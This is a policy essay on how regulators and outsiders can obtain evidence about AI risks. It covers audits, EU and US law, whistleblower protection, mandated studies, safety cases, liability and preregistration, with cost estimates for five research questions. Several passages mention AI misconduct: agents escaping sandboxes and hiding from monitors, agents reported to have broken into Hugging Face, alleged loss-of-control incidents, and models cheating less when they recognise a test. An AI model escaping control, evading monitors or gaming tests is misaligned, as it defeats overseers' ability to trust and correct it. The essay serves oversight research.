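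OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says the breach went beyond what their letter described and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, and it announced the four agreements five weeks later. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports don't identify the information or the outside group that received it.

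Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dismissals could discourage other employees either way, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they can discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

### Audits and research

Auditors check a company's claims or compare its conduct with a standard, while researchers study questions that may not have answers yet. If OpenAI says that it tests every new model for flattery, an auditor can check whether it ran the tests and whether they were any good. A researcher might study whether flattery makes lonely people lonelier, even if OpenAI has never claimed anything about that effect.

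The difference between auditing and research matters because companies write most of the claims that auditors check. If a company never claims that its chatbot is good for teenagers, an audit of its claims won't examine how the chatbot affects them. Apollo's assignment is mostly an audit, since it begins with four claims. METR's assignment at OpenAI is closer to research, although it covers only one training run.

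METR has done both kinds of work at Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. A good audit should check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, and METR could do this without finding out how much AI was really speeding up Anthropic's work.

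METR later investigated that question with deeper access. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Even well-informed outsiders therefore learned something new from the investigation.

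But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers know that METR saw evidence and changed its mind, but they can't judge the evidence themselves. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's secrets, and a policymaker who wants to rely on the estimate should ask for one.

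The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants to make audits routine, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, and AVERI argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

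The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and have to trust much of what the company tells them. The second and third involve broader access to the company and less reliance on its word. The fourth requires continuous checks that can detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. A hospital choosing a chatbot might be satisfied with the first level, but two governments that had agreed to limit dangerous AI would want the fourth.

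A scale like this helps readers compare reports, since "independently audited" could otherwise mean two days of interviews or two years of monitoring. But it measures the strength of an audit, not whether the auditor asked the most important questions. A company could reach the highest level for its protection against hackers even if nobody had checked whether its hiring software rejected more women than men.

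Auditors sometimes need to keep secrets from the company too. MINT Research describes an evaluation in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test questions, so it couldn't train its model to answer them. The evaluator didn't need to work inside Google to keep them hidden. A contract for an embedded evaluator should let her keep her tests private until she has finished them. This is harder if she has to write them on the company's laptop.

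### What European regulators can demand

A company can end a voluntary agreement, or never sign one. Regulators can get around this if the law lets them demand evidence.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 91 lets it require a developer to hand over documents and other information. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is obeying the law when that information isn't enough to tell. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require the developer to give them access to the model, including its source code.

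A company that refuses access or supplies false information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. That is a strong reason to cooperate, but a regulator has to know what to ask for, and neither article mentions private interviews with staff.

The AI Office could appoint METR or a university team under Article 92, which would solve the problem of companies choosing their own evaluators. But the evaluations would be for enforcing the law, so the experts couldn't study whatever interested them. The act also protects trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public might never see much of what the experts found. The Commission could help by publishing a summary of each evaluation that gives the question, the access the experts had and their main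 conclusions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on the companies. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if they show the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough. They can also skip it if they can't find suitable evaluators after looking early enough, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 working days. This second exception is realistic, because few organisations can test models for biological weapons risks, but it could become an excuse if a company offers such poor terms that no good evaluator applies.

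### Audit laws in the United States

American states began by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require outside evaluation, so a company could comply by reporting that there was none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

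Illinois has moved closer to compulsory audits. MINT Research says that deep access for auditors is becoming a legal obligation. It also reports that AVERI endorsed the bill that became SB 315, which the governor signed in 2026. The effectiveness of any audit law depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. A state could stop developers from picking lenient auditors by approving a pool of them and assigning them to companies.

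State officials can also get evidence by suing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its agents were involved in 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand documents and question employees under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit begins after the harm and can take years. A court may also keep the most sensitive documents secret, or the parties may settle before the public learns much.

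There is no comparable federal law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary but may have had some effect, since OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. However, the accord concerns safety controls, and a company could appoint an auditor to check those without letting anyone investigate a new question.

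Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. Evaluators would no longer depend on companies to invite them, but a department that answers to the president would run the testing. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

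### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger before any evaluator thinks to look for it. California's SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report that the company has broken the law, or that there is a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company.

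SB 53 wouldn't help much with ethics research, since harms such as loneliness fall well below its threshold. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but doesn't list outside evaluators. A safety researcher at OpenAI who told METR about a serious danger would therefore have less protection under the law than one who told the attorney general.

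European rules cover more people. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and self-employed workers as well as employees, so it might protect an embedded evaluator who reported a breach to a regulator. But it covers only reports of lawbreaking, and much of what an evaluator would want to publish involves none.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report certain AI dangers or violations of federal law. Like the testing bill, it will expire in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it. A state could make a smaller change sooner by adding approved evaluators to the list of people to whom employees can safely report a danger. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and a company that wanted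 to punish an employee who had talked to them would have to show separate misconduct.

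## Requiring companies to do the research themselves

Evaluators and whistleblowers can report what a company knows, but some evidence doesn't exist until the company produces it, for example by retraining GPT-4o without the thumbs-up signal. To learn whether ChatGPT makes its users lonelier, OpenAI might have to give some of them a different version and compare the two groups. Other evidence, such as staff's reasons for dismissing a safety alert, may be lost unless someone writes it down at the time.

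Companies sometimes produce this evidence without being legally required to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied the model's behavior in smaller runs. But OpenAI had an urgent reason to do this because its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and companies have much less reason to study loneliness.

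A government can push companies to do more research in four main ways, which leave them different amounts of choice.

| Instrument | What the government decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Spending quota | How much to spend | Which questions to study |
| Tax credit | How much of the cost to cover | Whether to do the research, and on what |
| Ordered study | The question, the method and the deadline | How to carry out the work |
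| Duty to assess risk | Which kinds of risk to cover | How closely to examine each one |

### Spending quotas

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. A legislature could turn this appeal into a legal quota.

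Companies could meet much of such a quota by relabelling work they already do. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on research, including $1 billion on what it calls safety. A one-third quota would require about $6.7 billion. If the company also counts $3 billion of human feedback training, $1.5 billion of cybersecurity and $1.5 billion of work on reliability, it reaches $7 billion without starting any new research. The company could use all of these labels honestly. Bengio and colleagues include robustness and better human oversight among the research they want.

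A narrower quota would be harder to evade. The government could require the same company to spend 1 percent of its research budget ($200 million) on neglected subjects from a published list, and have auditors check a sample of projects. But the company could still choose the least threatening project on each subject. A quota therefore works best when the problem is a general lack of effort and almost any serious work would help.

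### Tax credits

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25 percent tax credit for developers that research AI security and responsible development. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* lists eight qualifying areas, including alignment, fairness and data privacy. To claim the credit, a company would have to spend more on these areas than the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

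The earlier study costs 10 and is worth 3 to the company. With a 25 percent credit, the company would pay 7.5 and lose 4.5 instead of 7, so it still wouldn't do the study. The credit would have to exceed 70 percent for the study to be worth doing. Among studies that cost 10, a 25 percent credit changes the company's decision only on those worth between 7.5 and 10 to it, which it was already close to doing.

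The credit is an even weaker incentive to run a study that might embarrass the company. If the study has the same one in five chance as before of a finding that costs the company 50, the expected loss rises to 14.5. The publication rule doesn't solve this, because claiming the credit is voluntary. A company that found something terrible could give up a credit of 2.5 to avoid losing 50.

The details of the proposal could also make it weaker or more wasteful than it looks. In Haykel's hypothetical example, a company spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a $10 million benefit. He describes the benefit as tax-exempt income, which would save the company only $2.1 million at the 21 percent US corporate tax rate. A true credit would save it the full $10 million. But if the company had spent $39 million the year before, the government would be paying $10 million for $1 million of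 additional research. A credit at the same rate on only the increase would cost $250,000.

A deduction has similar limits. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a forum post, considers letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of their safety costs and concludes that the idea has more problems than benefits. At a 21 percent tax rate, the extra deduction would be worth about 10 cents for each dollar spent. A company with no taxable profit in a given year would get nothing from it that year. Haykel suggests making his credit refundable or tradable for companies in that position.

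### Ordering a particular study

A government that knows what it wants to find out can order a company to study it. American drug regulators have long done this. Since 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a company to study a serious risk of a drug already on sale. The FDA must first conclude that reports of side effects and its own monitoring won't be enough to assess the risk. The company then has to propose a timetable and report on its progress.

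Varenicline, a drug that helps people quit smoking, shows what such an order can achieve. After reports of suicidal behaviour among people taking it, the FDA added its most prominent warning in 2009 and required a large trial. The trial followed about 8,000 smokers, some with a history of psychiatric illness, and found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects. The FDA removed the warning in 2016. The result helped both the manufacturer, Pfizer, and smokers who might otherwise have avoided a useful drug. But it took seven years, and a chatbot company might replace its model a dozen times in that period.

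Many studies that the FDA orders are late or never begin. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half, and a fifth had not started. Fines for a continuing violation can reach $10 million, and a company with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in that much in a little over two hours. The FDA can also stop a company from selling the drug, but it hesitates when patients depend on the drug.

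In 2022, Congress partly addressed delays in follow-up trials of drugs that the FDA approves early on limited evidence. The agency can now require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug. An AI regulator could similarly let a company launch a companion chatbot for teenagers only after the first participants had joined a study of its effects, which would give the company a reason to start the study quickly.

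The order also has to specify the right comparison. To separate the effects of the three changes in the GPT-4o update, a regulator might order OpenAI to train one version with all of them and three that each leave out one. But if the reward signal and the memory change could each cause flattery alone, removing either one would make little difference. OpenAI could then truthfully report that neither change was necessary for the flattery. Testing all eight combinations would show that either change was enough to cause it. The regulator needs staff who can spot such mistakes in an order before the company starts training.

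It would be wrong to order a company to give suicidal users a version of its product that it expects to be more dangerous. The company could instead compare the current version with one it hopes is safer, once an independent ethics committee has approved the plan. Facebook caused an outcry in 2014 when it published an experiment that changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds without asking each of them for consent.

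### A duty to assess risk

Often a regulator doesn't know which study to order. It can instead require companies to look for risks and explain what they found.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do some of this research. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act defines these risks broadly enough to include harm to public health and fundamental rights. The act's code of practice concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company could therefore follow the code and do little research on discrimination.

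The quality of this work is hard to judge because companies send their full reports to the AI Office and may publish only summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, but it covers models used internally only in some cases, when the risk is that they might evade oversight.

The Digital Services Act has a longer public record. The largest platforms must assess their risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The first assessments were due in August 2023, but platforms didn't publish most of them until November 2024, after auditors had reviewed them. Civil society groups, coordinated by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, analysed the reports in 2025. They complained that platforms wrote mostly about what users post and too little about their own design choices, such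 as how they recommend videos. They also found few figures showing whether safety measures worked. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but readers can easily check the reports for missing figures themselves.

In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm its users. The Commission said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spent on the app at night. The law had required TikTok to assess these risks, but that didn't get the company to study obvious evidence it already had.

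The duty can still stop a company from launching a product before studying its risks. In April 2024, without first submitting a risk assessment, TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards. But a risk-assessment duty may also lead a company to abandon a product rather than study it. In this case, the withdrawal protected users, but nobody learned how addictive the rewards were.

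The Commission could improve ChatGPT's first assessment under the act by specifying a few measurements in advance, such as the share of unsafe replies early and late in long conversations, and by asking the provider of every chatbot it supervises for the same figures.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

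OpenAI proposed a similar requirement in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, because each more capable generation of models may behave in new ways.

Writing a safety case can reveal which experiments are missing. Suppose a company argues that an agent has a 1 percent chance of escaping its sandbox, the sealed environment where it trains, and that monitors would miss 10 percent of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1 percent. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitors miss half of escapes, the chance rises to 0.5 percent. To support the lower figure, the company has to test its monitors on agents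 capable of escaping, and only the company can run that test on its unreleased models.

OpenAI's guidelines ask for some research of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, companies should use copies of a model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. Storing records this way would cost little and make later investigations much more reliable. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public.

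The judges would also work for the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. Their performance reviews would take safety into account. Several vetoes are better than one, but all of these managers could lose money or status if the company fell behind its competitors. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to examine the arguments.

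In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it was using safety cases by November and admits that its new requirements were slowing its releases. The slowdown suggests the process has some effect. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the September plan would be enough, but considers it a huge improvement if OpenAI carries out all of it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more critical and see significant limitations in how alignment researchers have approached safety cases in general.

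OpenAI has not settled on how governments should enforce such requirements. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that the international standards OpenAI proposed that month would not automatically require government approval before release.

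On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the two would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with internal code. A regulator would need to run the measurement itself, because a company that measured its own model could delay its obligations by reporting a weaker score.

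### Liability

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to research how to prevent that harm, even if no regulator tells it what to study. This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, points out that no company could pay for a sufficiently serious catastrophe, so part of the loss would fall on the victims.

For example, suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a $300 million study would reduce the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. The study is worth $1 billion to society, but it saves the company at most $100 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay what the responsible company can't. If four more companies of the same size shared the liability, the study would save the five of them $500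 million. Each could contribute $60 million to the study and save $100 million.

Friedman suggests dividing the excess according to how risky each company is, perhaps judged by its computing power and AI revenue. Those figures are easy to measure, but they reflect a company's size more than how careful it is. Excellent safety research would lower the chance of a disaster but not the company's share of the bill.

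Liability can also discourage companies from writing down what they find. In 2025, current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company's lawyers had advised staff to describe findings more vaguely or to involve lawyers in sensitive research, which could keep it out of court. Meta denied suppressing research. If the allegation is true, the vaguer reports may also have been less useful to Meta's own engineers.

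Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making ignorance a poor defence. Bengio and colleagues propose holding developers responsible for foreseeable harm, including harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. A company that avoided studying its model could then be liable because it released the model without understanding it. The EU's new product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove that a company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective.

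A different approach is to limit the use of a company's research against it in court. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, and these analyses generally can't be used against them in court. Patients can still get their medical records. An AI law could protect a company's analysis of an incident in the same way, provided the company reported the incident promptly and victims could still obtain the underlying logs. Victims would lose some useful evidence, so the protection makes sense only if the analyses reach someone who can act on them.

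### Registering studies before they begin

A company required to do research can still influence what the public learns by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real harm. A company that runs it once will miss the harm 20 percent of the time. If it runs three such studies and publishes only the most reassuring, it can report finding no harm 49 percent of the time without falsifying any data.

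Drug companies' antidepressant trials show how much selective publication can matter. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 FDA-registered trials with what appeared in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. The drugs therefore looked much more effective to doctors who read the journals than to the FDA.

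An AI regulator could require a company to file its plan for a study before the study starts. The plan would name the model versions, the main measurement, the number of users or test messages, and how the company would analyse the results. The regulator could keep trade secrets sealed while making the study's existence public. If the company later changed its main measurement from users' loneliness to their satisfaction, the change would be obvious.

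Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI already has some of these features, since it names the claims Apollo will test. Apollo has also promised to publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, so an awkward claim will be harder to drop quietly.

A fixed publication date prevents a company from delaying bad news until its model is obsolete, but only if the date is enforced. American law requires many clinical trials to report results within a year of completion, but Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that only about 41 percent had done so. For AI, the regulator could receive the raw results as soon as a study ended, and publish a summary itself if the company missed the deadline.

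Court filings from 2025 allege that Meta abandoned a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. If Meta had registered the study's plan and committed to a publication date, outsiders could have read the results and judged the method for themselves.

Outside replication can catch mistakes and some kinds of manipulation. If the company keeps every model version from an experiment, an outside team can send them new test messages and score the answers for a small fraction of the cost of training. Repeating an experiment on millions of users is harder, but the team can rerun the analysis on the original data in a secure system.

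None of these safeguards prevents a company from investigating privately before it registers anything. It might train a small model for a few thousand dollars, find out which measurement makes the product look safe, and then file a plan to use that measurement. An evaluator inside the company could search its computing records for earlier experiments, but would find it hard to tell a small pilot from thousands of routine training runs. It is therefore safer for the regulator to choose the main measurement.

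## Choosing remedies for five research questions

Suppose a government has a research budget and is willing to pass new laws. It wants to know how often chatbots give harmful medical advice, whether they make people emotionally dependent, and how much energy and water a query uses. It also wants to know whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and whether one company's releases make its rivals hurry. Funding would help a lot in answering the question about medical advice, but much less with the other four. The cost estimates below are rough and assume that employing a researcher costs $150,000 a year.

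### Harmful medical advice

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Even one harmful answer per thousand of these users would affect more than 230,000 people a week.

Outsiders have already measured how often chatbots answer medical questions badly. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians grade 888 answers that four public chatbots gave in late 2024 to questions such as "Why is my stomach swollen and hard?" The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5 percent for Claude to 13 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. Only one physician graded the answers to each question, so different graders might have reached different figures.

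Newer models still make mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 4.7 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3 percent.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's health service underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). All 64 answers were about either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service made no such errors in 128 answers about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

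*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same asthma and diabetes cases. With the original instructions, which made the models choose one of four letters, they underestimated the urgency 17 percent of the time. The rate rose to 50 percent when the cases read like patients' messages and the models could answer in their own words. But in every one of those errors, the model had told the patient to get care the same day, which was scored as too slow. A funder should therefore pay for tests in several formats and publish the answers as well as the scores.

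Good answers also don't guarantee good decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults invented medical problems. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was worse than people who used a web search or whatever else they normally would. Users often left out important symptoms or ignored correct suggestions.

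This research is cheap. If two doctors each charged $150 an hour and spent ten minutes on each of 888 answers, grading would cost about $44,000. Repeating it every three months would cost less than $180,000 a year. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total.

Researchers also need permission, especially if they pose as suicidal patients. And they need a practical way to test the real product. Most studies use the programming interface because copying answers from ChatGPT by hand is slow. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put the same questions to GPT-5.3 both ways. GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue the conversation in 98 percent of answers in ChatGPT, but only 71 percent through the programming interface. The medical content differed less, and GPT-5.4 gave more invitations through the programming interface than in ChatGPT.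 Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to offer researchers an interface that reproduces what consumers see.

Even that interface wouldn't show what patients do with the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* shows how much records of real use can add. It examined a tool for clinicians in African primary care, and evaluators judged 115 of the tool's responses (7.8 percent) potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to follow that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and didn't act on it in the other 48.

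OpenAI rarely has medical records for ChatGPT's users. Researchers could ask volunteers to share these records along with their conversations, but people who became seriously ill or died after bad advice would be the least likely to take part.

### Emotional dependence

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotions. One analysed real use of the product, and the other was a randomised trial.

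In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed real use by searching more than three million conversations with software for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot. Most people showed few of these signs, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of them. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Over time, some became more emotional in their conversations and others less, but the team couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in their lives was responsible.

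In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for 28 days, randomly assigning them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with it, so dependence may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group that avoided chatbots.

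In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it, and gave the same figure for suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each group would be roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the definitions and counted only what its own systems detected, so the true numbers could be quite different.

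Given these figures, a trial of typical users would include so few people with that level of attachment that it could measure the average effect well and still miss the people whom ChatGPT harms most. Researchers could use OpenAI's records to identify those people but not to learn what made them dependent, so they need both the records and trials.

An outside team could run a better trial without OpenAI's help. It could randomly assign people to use a chatbot for 0, 5 or 30 minutes a day for six months. The 2025 trial paid $100 to everyone who finished its four weeks. At $100 a month, paying 2,000 people for six months would cost $1.2 million, and four researchers for two years would cost another $1.2 million. Of the 2,539 people who joined the 2025 trial, 981 completed it, so the team might have to recruit more than 5,000 for 2,000 to finish.

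Researchers need a right to access the records, and the one Europe gives them may not cover ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI is bringing advertising to ChatGPT across Europe. A company that sells advertising can earn more when people stay longer, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company study dependence.

To find out which features of ChatGPT cause dependence, a regulator could order OpenAI to compare versions on volunteers. But no study can show soon how today's chatbots will affect people over ten years.

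### Energy and water

Outsiders estimate energy use by combining what they know about chips with assumptions about the model. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023) assumed that each request in a conversation with a model like GPT-3 used 4 watt-hours. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimated 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to the newer GPT-4o. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) also arrived at 0.42, but by assuming a typical answer of 500 tokens at 3 joules each. If the typical answer were twice as long, that estimate would double, so the agreement between the two 0.42 figures is weak evidence that either is right.

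Google measured its own systems and published the results in August 2025. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. A narrower method that others had used would have given 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

Google's measurement left out the energy used to train the model, the water power stations used to generate its electricity, and prompts for images and video. A six-second video can take about 115 watt-hours, nearly 500 times as much as Google's median text prompt.

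The median can also fail to reflect heavy use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one long task uses 24, the median is still 0.24, but the average is about 0.48. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about half of the energy.

A grant can pay for measurements of energy per query on open models. Renting eight chips for a week at $3 an hour each would cost about $4,000. But energy per query also depends on how many users' requests a company processes together and how long its chips sit idle, and only the company knows these figures.

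The missing input is therefore the company's willingness to measure and publish, and the best remedy is a legal duty to do both. The law should specify one method and require companies to report their total energy and water use, along with averages for text, images and video. An auditor could then compare the totals with the company's electricity and water bills. Each company might need four staff and an outside audit, at a cost of about $1 million a year.

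Even with perfect metering, nobody can know each query's share of the training energy while a model is still in use, because the share depends on how many queries the model answers before the company retires it. Suppose training a model uses 50 gigawatt-hours. Each query's share is 0.1 watt-hours if the model answers 500 billion queries, but 0.5 watt-hours if it answers only 100 billion.

### Behaviour during tests

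A safety test is misleading if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being watched. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models' reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research showing that models change their behaviour when they detect a test.

An outsider can look for this by giving an agent the opportunity to cheat in 1,000 tasks that look like tests and 1,000 that look like ordinary work. At 400,000 tokens a task and $25 per million tokens, the experiment would cost $20,000. If the agent cheated in 2 percent of the apparent tests and 6 percent of the ordinary tasks, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

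But something other than recognition might explain the gap, because small changes in a task can have large effects. In one of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer the same question in its own words.

Access to the model's weights helps separate these explanations. A researcher could look for activity inside the model that appears when it recognises a test, then suppress that activity. If the agent then cheated more in apparent tests, it had probably behaved well before because it recognised them. For a closed model, the researcher would need the company's permission to do this.

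Researchers need training records to learn why the model cheats less on tasks that look like tests. Perhaps its training tasks looked like tests, and the company penalised cheating only on those tasks. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training could show whether the difference appeared after it trained on them. To confirm this explanation, the company would have to retrain the model without those tasks.

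An embedded evaluator suits this question best. Six people working for four months would cost about $300,000. Computing could easily add $400,000, which is what the investigators at OpenAI used in six days.

No experiment can rule out the problem entirely, because a model that is very good at recognising tests might identify all of them, including those designed to look real. Logs of its ordinary work are a better check, but they help only if somebody can spot the misbehaviour in them.

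### Releases that hurry rivals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In between, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". These facts suggest that ChatGPT led Google to launch Bard sooner, but they don't show when Google would otherwise have launched it or whether Google skipped any safety tests.

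A researcher could compile a timeline of every major release in three months for less than $40,000. But releases are now so frequent that many will be close together by coincidence. If a company's rivals release 20 models a year at random times, there is a 32 percent chance that at least one will appear in the week after any given launch. Two companies may also release models close together because both want to announce them at the same conference.

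Internal documents could show much more. Suppose a company plans in March to launch a model in June after eight weeks of safety tests. A rival releases a model on 10 April. Two days later, managers move the launch to May, cut the tests to three weeks and give the rival's model as the reason. Records of these decisions would be strong evidence that the rival's release led the company to launch earlier and test less.

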